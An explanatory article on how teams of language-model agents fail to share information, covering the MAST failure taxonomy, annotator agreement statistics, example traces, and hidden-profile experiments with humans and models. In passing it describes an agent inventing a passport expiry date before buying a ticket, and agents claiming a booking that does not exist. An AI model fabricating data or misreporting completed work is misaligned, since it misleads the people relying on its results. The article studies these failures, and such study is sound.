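# Withheld information, ignored peers and unasked questions in teams of language-model agents

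## How agents in a team exchange information, and three ways the exchange fails

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, each built on a large language model, that exchange messages while working on a shared task, such as writing software, researching a question on the web or dealing with customers. The agents usually hold different information, so the outcome depends on whether each fact reaches the agent that needs it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of these systems into fourteen kinds, three of which concern this exchange of information. In information withholding, an agent does not pass on something that another needs. In ignored input, an agent disregards what another has told it. In failure to ask for clarification, an agent acts on unclear or missing information when it could have asked.

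### Agents, contexts and handoffs

A language model takes in text and generates more text. It becomes an agent when the software around it supplies instructions, keeps a record of what has happened and carries out the actions the model writes down, such as running a search, editing a file or sending a message. Engineers call most of these actions tool calls. The software adds the result of each call to the record and runs the model again on the longer record, until the model writes a final answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in its engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

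Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) that go into a model when it generates output. An agent's context includes its instructions, the messages it has received, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier outputs. The model also has general knowledge from training, such as the fact that border officers turn away travellers with expired passports. But an agent has the information that a particular traveller's passport has expired only if it is in the agent's own context. If it is only in a teammate's context, the agent does not have it, even if both run on the same model.

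A message is text that one agent writes and the software places in another agent's context. A handoff occurs when one agent passes work or results to another in a message. Many teams also have a supervisor, an agent that divides the task and directs the others. Developers also call the supervisor a "lead agent", "orchestrator" or "manager".

Developers decide how much information passes between agents at a handoff, and two current toolkits have opposite defaults. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide for developers, uses the word more narrowly, for a transfer of control to a specialist such as a refunds agent. The specialist receives the whole previous conversation by default, but a developer can add a filter that shortens it, for example by removing every tool call. In Anthropic's toolkit, a supervisor starts a subagent for each subtask. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the subagent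 receives its own instructions, its tool definitions, the project's standing notes and a prompt written by the supervisor, but none of the supervisor's conversation or tool results. It returns only its final message, so a subagent may read dozens of files and return one paragraph, which the supervisor may then shorten further for the user. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far, but it also returns only its final message.

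### Why builders divide the work

Builders accept such a narrow channel because dividing the work among agents has advantages. Several agents can work at once, so independent subtasks take only as long as the slowest one. Each agent can have detailed instructions that would be irrelevant to the others, and only the tools it needs. Anthropic gives the example of a document reviewer that can read files but not change them. Contexts also stay shorter, because the files one agent reads don't fill the context of another.

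A Claude Opus 4 supervisor with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test in 2025. Some of that gain probably comes from using more tokens. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, while agents in general used about four times as many. Anthropic also warned that teams were a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the current guide to an experimental feature of its coding tool, still recommends a single session or plain subagents for sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* likewise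 advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can.

Sharing everything would remove the problem, but the reasons for dividing the work often make this impossible. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) gives the example of a code repository too large for any single context window. Coding agents inspect different files because no one agent could hold them all, and for the same reason none could take in everything the others have read. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the same point about the supervisor, whose context would overflow if it held everything in its subagents' contexts.

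So the sender has to choose what to include without seeing the recipient's context, which means guessing what the recipient lacks. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the supervisor left out too much, sending instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

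### The three failures

Suppose that agent A's context holds a fact f, that agent B's context does not, and that B is about to take a decision which depends on f. The failures then come down to these:

- Information withholding: A could send f to B before the decision and does not.
- Failure to ask for clarification: B's context shows that something is missing or unclear, B could ask for it, and B acts anyway, usually on a guess.
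- Ignored input: f reaches B's context in a message and is still there when B decides, and B acts as if it had not arrived.

An agent can withhold information only if it has a channel to its teammate, and it can fail to ask only if it has someone to ask. If B checks A's message against other evidence and finds it wrong, B has disagreed with the message, not ignored it. Cemri and colleagues count input as ignored only when an agent disregards it or does not adequately consider it, and deciding what is adequate takes some judgement. Identifying withheld information takes more, because their definition includes facts that could have affected another agent's decision even if A had no sign of that at the time. A reader who knows how the run ended may therefore find a fact important that looked trivial when A came across it.

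An invented example shows how each of the three failures can lead to the same bad result. Two agents are booking a 10 May trip from London to Nairobi for a traveller whose passport expired on 2 March. The records agent can open her documents. The booking agent can buy tickets but has no access to the documents. In all three versions, the booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket that the traveller cannot use.

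In the withholding version, the airline's form requires only a name and a passport number, and the booking agent asks for those. The records agent opens a scan of the passport, which puts the expiry date into its context, but replies with only the name and number. The reply fully answers the request, and nothing in the booking agent's context indicates that anything is missing, so there is no further question it clearly should have asked.

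The setup has to change to show a failure caused only by not asking. The records agent now runs only when the booking agent calls it, so it cannot volunteer anything. The airline's form requires an expiry date, which the booking agent doesn't have. The booking agent could get the date with one call to the records agent, but it makes up a plausible date in 2031 and pays.

In the version with ignored input, the records agent writes to the booking agent that the passport expired on 2 March and that the traveller must renew it before she flies. The booking agent receives the message, but in its next output it compares three fares and buys the cheapest without mentioning the passport. Instructing the records agent to report any problem with the documents might have saved the trip in the withholding version, but it wouldn't help here because the records agent has already reported the problem.

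Researchers can also enforce the same separation through rules about what agents may say. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) has agents play a game in which they move objects under constraints, and each has to learn some of the constraints from its partner. In one condition, agents may volunteer constraints but may not ask for them. In another, they may ask, but may share a constraint only after the partner has asked about an object it involves. A third condition allows both, and a fourth allows neither. The first condition rules out a failure to ask as the reason a constraint was not shared, and the second rules out a failure to volunteer it.

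Ordinary systems mostly allow both, so one run can contain two failures at once. If the records agent in the second version of the trip could write unprompted, but read the expiry date and stayed silent, the ticket would result from both withholding and failure to ask. Cemri and colleagues give a real case from a team they built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to work in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The supervisor agent held the user's login details, and a separate agent for each app had that app's documentation. The phone agent did not tell the supervisor what username format the login required, and the supervisor did not ask. The logins failed repeatedly, and so did the task. The researchers use the case to illustrate withholding, but a question from the supervisor might have saved the task just as well.

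The definitions speak of two agents, and whether an agent that works alone is safe from such failures is a separate question.

### Lost messages and deliberate concealment

Sometimes the software fails to deliver a message that an agent has tried to send. In Claude Code's agent teams, each agent's mailbox is a file on disk, and Anthropic describes several ways a message can be lost. If the disk is full, the write fails and the sending agent receives an error. If an entry in the mailbox does not match the message format, the software reports the error and deletes the entry. In one permission mode, a classifier reviews every message before delivery and can block it. If the warning about the passport had been lost in one of these ways, that alone would not mean the records agent had withheld it or the booking agent had ignored it. But if the records agent receives an error and moves on when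 it could try again, it is withholding the warning from that point, because it has good evidence that the warning did not arrive.

An agent can also lose text after receiving it. Anthropic's 2025 research system cut off contexts above 200,000 tokens, so its supervisor saved its plan to a separate memory. A warning that came early in a long run may be gone by the time of the purchase. Cemri and colleagues classify this loss of conversation history as a system design flaw, separate from ignored input. The definition above therefore requires f to still be in B's context when B decides. They add that lost history, ignored input and withholding can all produce the same visible symptom, missing information.

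"Withholding" here implies no motive, so the term covers an agent that opened the scan for the passport number and wrote nothing about the date. Deliberate concealment requires conflicting goals, as when a seller's agent doesn't mention a fault because the buyer's agent would then offer less. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* lists unequal information and conflicting goals as two separate features of multi-agent systems. The two travel agents have only unequal information, but that seems to be enough for withholding to occur. In *AsymPuzl* (2025), two agents each receive part of the clues to a puzzle and exchange messages until both have the solution. They share the goal and may send each other everything, yet most of the agents in the experiments did not do so by default.

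### Traces, LLM annotators and Cohen's kappa

A reader needs the full log of a run, called its trace, to tell these cases apart. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results among a trace's contents. With the trace of the Nairobi booking, a reader could follow the expiry date from the scan into the records agent's context, check whether a message passed it on, and, if so, see what the booking agent did next. A trace alone may not show whether the task succeeded, because an agent may write at the end that it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

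Traces are also long. Those that Cemri and colleagues studied closely averaged over 15,000 lines, and each of six experts spent more than twenty hours on the first 150. For larger collections researchers turn to an LLM annotator, a language model that reads traces and labels the failures in them. Its labels are worth something only if they match those of careful people, and the usual measure of the match is Cohen's kappa:

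κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The correction matters most for rare failures. Suppose two labellers each find withholding in 10 of 100 traces. Random labelling at that rate would produce agreement on about 82 traces, nearly all of them ones where neither labeller finds withholding. If the labellers agree on 94 traces, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only about 0.67.

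Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model as their annotator. When its instructions included examples of labelled traces, it reached 94% accuracy against human experts, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, accuracy was 89% and kappa was 0.58. These figures cover all fourteen labels in the scheme, so they do not measure how well the model recognises withholding in particular. The researchers also warn that an automated labeller may confuse failures with similar symptoms.

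## Failures labelled in 1,642 runs of seven agent frameworks

Cemri and colleagues, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,642 traces. They used the language model o1 as annotator, which let them count failures in far more traces than six experts could read. They presented the results in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They call their list of fourteen failure modes MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy).

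The traces come from seven frameworks, which are ready-made designs for teams of agents. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as CEO, programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing code, and in AG2, agents solve maths problems by conversing. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose teams. The seventh is the AppWorld team with the phone agent. Most of the runs used either GPT-4o, released in May 2024, or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Another 400 traces come from open models, including Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, whose weights anyone can download.

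### How the researchers arrived at fourteen categories

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from their material instead of starting with a list. The experts read about 150 traces, described what had gone wrong, compared the descriptions and merged those that seemed to describe the same thing. Categories made this way describe things that agents have actually done, but the boundaries between them depend on which cases the experts read, and another group of readers might have drawn them differently.

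Three annotators independently labelled the same traces to test whether other people could apply the categories. Agreement was low in the first round, with a kappa of 0.24. The annotators then discussed their disagreements, revised the categories and labelled new traces, and kappa rose to 0.92 in one later round and 0.84 in another. These two values average 0.88, the figure in the published paper's abstract.

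That figure covers the whole list and is weak evidence of agreement on the rarer failures. The researchers' released file of human labels contains only 19 traces, spread over four rounds. The list had 18 categories in the first round, 17 in the next two and 14 in the last, so the annotators tested the final list in a single round, probably on about five traces. If withholding occurs in one run out of fifty, five traces most likely contain no example of it. The annotators could then have reached a high kappa even if they would have disagreed about every case of withholding.

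o1 checked every trace in the full collection for each of the fourteen failures. It found 77% of the failures that people had found (a recall of 0.77). About one in six of the failures it reported had not been found by people (a precision of 0.83).

### What the labels mean and how often they occur

The fourteen failure modes fall into three groups. All three failures of communication belong to the group that Cemri and colleagues call inter-agent misalignment.

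| Group | Failure mode | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
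| Inter-agent misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| Task verification | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
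| Task verification | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

MAST's definitions of these three failures are slightly broader than the ones used for the Nairobi booking. Not asking a question counts as a failure even if nobody could have answered it. Withholding information covers "insights", such as conclusions the agent has reached, as well as data, and ignoring input covers recommendations as well as facts.

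The other labels in the group are easy to confuse with these. For example, a mismatch between reasoning and action occurs when an agent's reasoning points to one action but the agent takes another. If the action is a message, the same behaviour can also be withholding.

The fourteen percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs. Withholding makes up 0.85% of the failures the annotator found. Working out how many runs contain it also requires knowing how many labels a typical run has.

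Figures in Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* allow an estimate of this. The lab republished the labels for 1,242 of the traces, all from GPT-4o and Claude, so the 400 missing traces are probably from open models. For each combination of framework and model, the lab gives the fraction of the fourteen labels that the annotator marked as present. Multiplying that fraction by fourteen gives the average number of labels per run.

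| Framework and model | Fraction of labels present | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|
| AG2, Claude | 0.2061 | 2.9 |
| AG2, GPT-4o | 0.1975 | 2.8 |
| MetaGPT, Claude | 0.1743 | 2.4 |
| Magentic-One, GPT-4o | 0.1733 | 2.4 |
| ChatDev, GPT-4o | 0.1544 | 2.2 |
| MetaGPT, GPT-4o | 0.1544 | 2.2 |
| AppWorld, GPT-4o | 0.0881 | 1.2 |
| OpenManus, GPT-4o | 0.0881 | 1.2 |
| HyperAgent, Claude | 0.0881 | 1.2 |

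With 1.2 to 2.9 labels per run, withholding would occur in roughly 1% to 2.5% of runs, or about 17 to 40 of the 1,642. Ignored input would occur in about 2% to 5.5% of runs, and failure to ask in about 8% to 20%. These estimates are rough because they apply rates from one part of the collection to the whole. Still, they suggest that failure to ask is fairly common in these systems and that the other two failures are rare, at least as the annotator labels them.

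### How the rates vary with the framework and the model

Changing the model made less difference than changing the framework. In MetaGPT, runs with Claude had an average of 2.4 failure labels and runs with GPT-4o had 2.2. The gap between the two models was even smaller in AG2. But the average for runs with GPT-4o ranged from 1.2 in AppWorld to 2.8 in AG2.

The frameworks worked on different tasks, so their label counts do not show that AG2 is a worse design than the AppWorld team. AG2 solved maths problems, HyperAgent repaired software, and the AppWorld team operated apps on a user's behalf. The number of labels also depends on how many kinds of failure an annotator can recognise in a trace, and a team that fails at the first login may not get far enough to make many other mistakes. The comparison between models within MetaGPT or AG2 is fairer, but it covers only two models of about the same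 generation.

The shares of particular failures also changed a lot as the collection grew. In an earlier version of the paper, based on about 200 traces, failure to ask accounted for 11.65% of labels, withholding for 1.66% and ignored input for 0.17%. These percentages fit a total of 601 labels, of which 70 would be failure to ask, 10 withholding and one ignored input. In the larger collection, the share of failure to ask fell by about two fifths, the share of withholding fell by half, and the share of ignored input rose to eleven times its earlier level.

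The shares changed between the two versions because the researchers added traces from different mixtures of frameworks, tasks and models, not because the agents changed their behaviour. So 1.9% is best read as a description of this collection, and someone who builds a new team of agents has little reason to expect ignored input to make up the same share of its failures.

### Traces from AppWorld and HyperAgent

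The phone login in AppWorld failed because the supervisor used the wrong username format. The case shows how two of the failures can keep each other going over several messages. When the supervisor first asked for a login, the phone agent might reasonably have assumed that the username was correct.

That assumption was much harder to defend after the first failed attempt. Either agent could then have ended the loop with one sentence. The phone agent had the app's documentation and an error in its context, and could have told the supervisor what was wrong. The supervisor knew the login had failed and could have asked what the app required.

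In another AppWorld run, an agent used a password as an access token, which is a string that an app issues after a successful login and that the agent must include in later requests. The agent could have asked how to get the token, but it went ahead with the wrong kind of value, much as the booking agent in the invented example made up an expiry date. More willingness to share wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a teammate that had already sent the password might have seen no sign that anything else was missing.

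HyperAgent provides a clearer case of withholding. Its Planner agent decides what the team should do next, and its Navigator agent searches the code and reports back. In one run, the Navigator's reasoning included a fix for the bug, but its message to the Planner contained only snippets of code.

The Navigator had done its job as a search agent and returned relevant snippets. But the Planner could not read the Navigator's reasoning, so it had to repeat the analysis to get from the snippets to the fix, and it might not reach the same conclusion. It also had no particular reason to ask for more, because the snippets did not show that the Navigator had already solved the problem.

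This kind of omission is visible only because the trace includes the Navigator's reasoning. If a framework logged only messages and tool calls, a reader would see an agent that searched the code and returned what it found. Withheld conclusions may therefore be easier to find in some frameworks than in others, even if agents withhold them equally often in all of them.

### One behaviour with two labels

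The paper's appendix contains a second HyperAgent run in which the Navigator behaves in almost the same way. Its message to the Planner leaves out the important part of what it had found. Yet Cemri and colleagues give the first run as an example of withholding and this one as an example of a mismatch between reasoning and action.

Both labels are defensible, because the Navigator's message doesn't follow from its reasoning and also withholds information the Planner needs. MAST allows several labels for one run, so an annotator could apply both, but the two examples suggest that annotators don't always do so.

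The choice has a large effect on the count, because mismatches make up 13.2% of all labels and withholding only 0.85%. If just one in fifteen of the mismatches were a message like the Navigator's, relabelling them would double the share of withholding. The true share might be higher still, but the published figures aren't enough to tell by how much. Someone would have to check each trace labelled as a mismatch to see whether another agent lacked the missing information when it made its decision.

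The label also affects what a developer does next. If the failure is labelled a mismatch, the developer may try a model that follows its own reasoning more reliably. If it is labelled withholding, the obvious step is to change the handoff, for example by requiring the Navigator to state any fix it has in mind. For the run in the appendix, changing the handoff seems easier and more likely to work.

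### How far the labels can be trusted

The annotator's accuracy of 94%, together with its recall and precision, implies that it reported a failure in about 3% of the cases where people had found none. This error rate matters little for a common failure such as repeated steps. If the annotator made this error as often with withholding, it would produce about 47 false labels in 1,642 runs, more than the 17 to 40 runs estimated to have the label at all. It must therefore make the error less often with withholding than it does on average, but many of the withholding labels could still be wrong. Only a separate measurement of precision for withholding would show how many.

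In the labels as Stanford AIMS Lab republished them, AppWorld, OpenManus and HyperAgent have the same rate, 0.0881, which is what 37 labels in 30 runs would give. ChatDev and MetaGPT with GPT-4o also have identical rates. These frameworks have different designs, and several of them worked on different tasks, so three equal totals would be quite a coincidence if the annotator had labelled each set of traces separately.

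The totals may be equal because labels from one framework were copied to others, either in the original dataset or when the lab converted it. Equal totals alone don't prove this, since 37 labels can be spread over fourteen failures in many ways. Comparing the labels run by run would show whether they are the same. Until then, the rates for individual frameworks may be unreliable, especially those for AppWorld and HyperAgent, which supplied the clearest examples of withholding.

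Of the first ten ChatDev runs in the public dataset, five have none of the first twelve failures on the list. Two are labelled with failure to ask, and one with withholding. The run labelled with withholding also has labels for disobeying the task, repeating steps, not recognising when to stop, failing to ask, drifting from the task, a mismatch between reasoning and action, and ending too early. A second public copy of the dataset matches the first on all twelve labels for these ten runs, except that only one of the copies also labels the withholding run with ignored input.

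A run with eight or nine failures is poor evidence about the effect of any one of them. An agent may have withheld information that would have saved the project, or the project may already have been beyond saving. The annotator may also have become more willing to apply further labels after seeing nearly everything in the run go wrong.

Another claim in the study is that withholding occurs almost only in runs that fail. The claim rests on rates of 5.0% and 5.6%, which match one run in 20 and one run in 18. If those are the counts, the evidence consists of two runs. It would still make sense for withholding to be especially harmful, since the agent that needs the information may have no way to notice that it is missing.

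Two runs could easily both be failures by chance. ChatDev solved only a third of its tasks on ProgramDev, the set of programming problems used in the main study, so a label assigned at random to one of its runs would land on a failed run two times in three. If the second framework failed equally often, two random labels would both land on failed runs 44% of the time.

The released labels alone can't show whether runs with communication failures fail more often. Each record contains the framework, model, task set, trace and fourteen labels, but no separate field for whether the run succeeded. A researcher would have to determine the outcome of every run again and then compare the rates. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that communication failures cause runs to fail, because hard tasks may lead to more of both. Identifying the agent and message that caused a failure is a separate task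 from labelling the run.

### Attempts to repair ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on each of two frameworks. One changed the agents' instructions, and the other changed the topology, meaning which agents there are and how work passes between them.

In ChatDev, the researchers used new prompts to instruct the agents to keep to their roles and respect the hierarchy of the simulated company. This raised the success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. For the change in topology, they replaced a one-way process with one that let agents return to earlier stages and revise work after a review. This brought the rate to 40.6%.

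The gains look large partly because the set was small. The three percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 tasks, so the new prompts would have added three successes over the baseline and the new topology five. The gains are encouraging, but another 32 tasks could give a noticeably different result, and the improved ChatDev still failed on well over half of the original set.

The AG2 experiment used 200 school-level maths problems from GSM-Plus. The original team had a student agent and an assistant that could run Python code. A new prompt with a clearer structure and a section on verification raised accuracy with GPT-4 from 84.75% to 89.75%. The alternative topology had one agent reason through the problem, another write code, and a third check their answers and, if necessary, prompt further debate. This reached only 85.5% with GPT-4, hardly better than the original, but 88.8% with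 GPT-4o, so the value of the design seems to depend on the model.

None of these repairs isolates withholding, ignored input or failure to ask. The verification section in AG2's prompt could help an agent catch its own arithmetic errors without changing what it tells its partner. ChatDev's new topology gives agents more opportunities to exchange information, but also more attempts at the code. The researchers ran their annotator on traces from before and after the changes. This comparison shows which labels became more or less common, but not which of several simultaneous changes was responsible or whether fewer communication failures led to the extra successes.

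A more direct test would change one thing about the messages while keeping the model, the tasks and the number of attempts fixed. In HyperAgent, for instance, the test could require the Navigator to include its proposed fix in every report. If the Planner then solved more bugs, the omission had been causing some of the team's failures. If it solved no more, the Planner had either been finding the fix itself or was ignoring the one it received.

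### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues do not expect better base models alone to solve these problems. Their main evidence is the ChatDev experiment, in which the success rate rose although the model stayed the same, so some of the failures must have come from how the team was organised.

They also doubt that standard message formats will do much to reduce the communication failures. Protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent help tools and agents from different companies exchange data, but the agents in these traces already belonged to the same framework and could write to each other in ordinary language. The Navigator could have sent its fix to the Planner. The researchers think agents like this one don't adequately work out what their teammates need to know.

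That diagnosis fits the HyperAgent and AppWorld traces well, but it is less clear that it supports pessimism about better models. The ChatDev result shows that a better design helps a given model, but a better model might help too. Developers could train models to be better at working out what a teammate lacks. The comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cannot rule out that this would help, since neither model was clearly ahead of the other. A stronger test would run the same frameworks on the same tasks with models several generations apart and count the three failures separately.

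The newest model named in the study dates from February 2025, and o1, which supplied the labels, dates from 2024. The percentages describe how teams built on models of that period failed, as labelled by o1. They should not be taken as estimates for teams built on models from 2026.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues have since tried to turn MAST into a tool for developers. In a later post about the annotator, they argue that teams need a quick way to decide from traces what to change, because developers can otherwise spend days searching through logs. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) joined engineers from IBM Research to apply the taxonomy to ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations. Its agents investigate incidents, query logs and metrics, and propose actions for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. The benchmark normally gives a single success rate. The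 researchers used MAST to add a profile of the failures in each run, which could show that two agents with the same score needed different repairs.

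## Group decisions in which each agent holds a private fact

A label in a trace may record that an agent withheld a fact, but it can't show whether the team would have succeeded with that fact. To find out, experimenters run the same task twice, once with the facts divided among the members and once with every member knowing all of them, and compare the decisions. Psychologists have studied human groups this way since the 1980s, and computer scientists have now adapted the method for language-model agents.

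The method uses hidden profile tasks, in which a group chooses between several options. Every member receives the shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and at least one fact that nobody else has. The group can tell which option is right only by combining these private facts. In the full profile condition, every member has all the facts from the start, so the results show how hard the choice is when nobody has to pass on information.

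### What human groups do

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose between three invented candidates for student body president. The experimenters wrote 16 items about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the rest were neutral. When every student read all the items, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

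In the other groups, each student read 30 of the 48 items, and six of those 30 were private. In one version, B looked best at first because each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. A second version split the group's first preferences between B and C. Across both versions, only 18% of 38 groups chose A, although each group had all 48 items between its members. In the version that favoured B, discussion raised support for B from 61% of students to 75%. The experimenters had warned all the students that other members might have different information.

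Stasser and Titus attribute the result to two biases in what people bring up. First, shared facts come up more often because more people can mention them. If each member has probability p of mentioning any given fact they know, a private fact comes up with probability p, but a fact that all n members know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 and four members, that is 30% for a private fact and 76% for a shared one. Second, people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. The students' memories fit this account. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided facts remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had already read, but not noticeably more of the bad points they could have learned from each other.

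*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) is a meta-analysis of 65 studies of this kind. Groups mentioned about two standard deviations more shared facts than private ones, and groups with divided facts were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with all the facts. The number of private facts that come out seems to matter most. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three worked out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

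Sharing the facts does not always lead people to the right choice, because they tend to judge new facts in light of their first preference. Later experiments suggest that almost half of human groups would still choose wrongly if their members shared every fact.

### The evacuation task, fact by fact

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, ICML 2026) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks for language-model agents. In one task, four agents act as the leaders of a village facing a disaster and must choose whether to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill.

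| Fact | Who has it |
|---|---|
| A bridge over the river leads to West City | All four agents |
| A tunnel leads to East Town | All four agents |
| A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill | All four agents |
| Hotels in West City are ready and have supplies | All four agents |
| East Town offers shelter and volunteers | All four agents |
| The school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy | All four agents |
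| A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill | All four agents |
| The river is just below the bridge | Agent 1 |
| A dam upstream will release water in a minute | Agent 2 |
| The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | Agent 3 |
| A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Agent 4 |

The seven shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. It has the least comfortable shelter, and one of the two ways to reach it is closed.

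The agents need to combine their private facts in pairs. Agent 1 knows that the river is high, but the bridge is still above water. Agent 2 knows that more water is coming, which is dangerous only if the river is already high. Together, these facts mean that the bridge is about to flood, which rules out West City. Agent 3 knows that the truck was heading to the tunnel, and agent 4 knows that a fire has stopped the truck, but not where. Together, these facts suggest that the fire has closed the tunnel, which rules out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway because the mudslide has blocked only the trails.

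One silent agent can be enough to lead the group to a bad decision. If only agents 1 and 2 mention their private facts, the group can rule out West City, but it will probably choose East Town and send the villagers towards the fire.

Unlike the students in 1985, the agents get no warning that their information may differ. Each agent gets its eight facts in random order, with the private one unmarked, and instructions to reply in one or two sentences. The agent that knows about the dam has no sign that its teammates don't, but failing to mention it still counts as withholding.

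Li and colleagues tested people and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on this task and two others they wrote by hand. The 96 human participants chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes and earned more if they chose correctly. Scores are the average share of group members who picked the right option.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 |
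| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed just over half the gap for people, but less than a third for GPT-4.1.

### How GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered the tasks

Besides the three handwritten tasks, HiddenBench contains five that Li and colleagues adapted from earlier human studies and 57 that GPT-4.1 generated. GPT-4.1 received a set of design rules and an example, a variant of the evacuation task in which West City is the right answer. The rules required one private fact per participant and shared facts that pointed to a particular wrong option. They also required that leaving out any one private fact would leave the answer uncertain.

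GPT-4.1 agents then answered each generated task without discussion, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with divided facts. Li and colleagues kept the 57 of 200 candidate tasks on which the agents' accuracy was at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with divided facts.

GPT-4.1 therefore wrote most of the tasks, chose their correct answers and decided which tasks were clear enough to keep. Its high accuracy when given all the facts partly results from that selection. Scores from other companies' models are a better check on whether the tasks make sense, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 0.981 with all the facts. The filter used only answers given before discussion, so it did not directly select tasks on which discussion fails. But it may have favoured tasks with very tempting decoys, which could make a group's first preference unusually hard to change.

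### Results for fifteen models

Li and colleagues ran ten sessions of every task with each of 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Groups with the facts divided among their agents averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best group score, 0.671, followed by Gemini-2.5-Flash with 0.550. Discussion barely changed GPT-5-Nano's accuracy (−0.004). Models that reasoned well alone did not always do well in groups. Groups of GPT-5 agents, set to use minimal reasoning, scored 0.750 below single GPT-5 agents that had all the facts, the largest gap of any model tested. The GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, were among the newest in the test.

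These failure rates are far higher than the estimated rate of withholding in Cemri and colleagues' traces. Much of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. In HiddenBench, one missing fact can lead the group to the wrong decision, and no agent can look that fact up. In coding tasks, an agent can often find a bug in the files even if its teammate doesn't mention it.

The transcripts suggest that the better groups acknowledge new facts and ask for missing ones. Agents running on Gemini-2.5-Pro did both, writing, for example, "Your point about the dam is new to me". Agents running on weaker models often settled on an option at once, with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town". This is premature consensus, agreement before the members have shared the evidence they hold.

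### More talk, larger groups and dissenting agents

Lengthening the discussion helped only up to a point. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 0.108 after five rounds, 0.200 after ten, 0.233 after fifteen and 0.133 after twenty. Li and colleagues think that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but with only three tasks, the drop at twenty rounds could also be chance.

Instructions made more of a difference. Telling agents to be cooperative left accuracy between 0.200 and 0.242. Telling them that others might have different facts raised it to 0.367, and telling them to share everything raised it to 0.467. That is double the ordinary score but well below the 0.733 that GPT-4.1 reached with all the facts. The limit of one or two sentences per reply may have held the agents back, because eight facts hardly fit in that space.

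Discussion helped larger groups less. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 0.348 in groups of three, by 0.250 in groups of four and by only 0.006 in groups of seven. This could happen even if agents in larger groups were just as willing to share. Suppose the group needs every fact, and each of n agents independently mentions its private fact with probability q. The chance that all the facts are shared is then qⁿ. With q = 0.7, that is 34% for three agents, 24% for four and 8% for seven.

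The decline is uneven, however. Groups of six gained 0.197, three times as much as groups of five. Li and colleagues generated new tasks for the larger groups, with only five tasks for each size, so some of the differences probably come from the tasks. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and divide its private facts among more or fewer agents.

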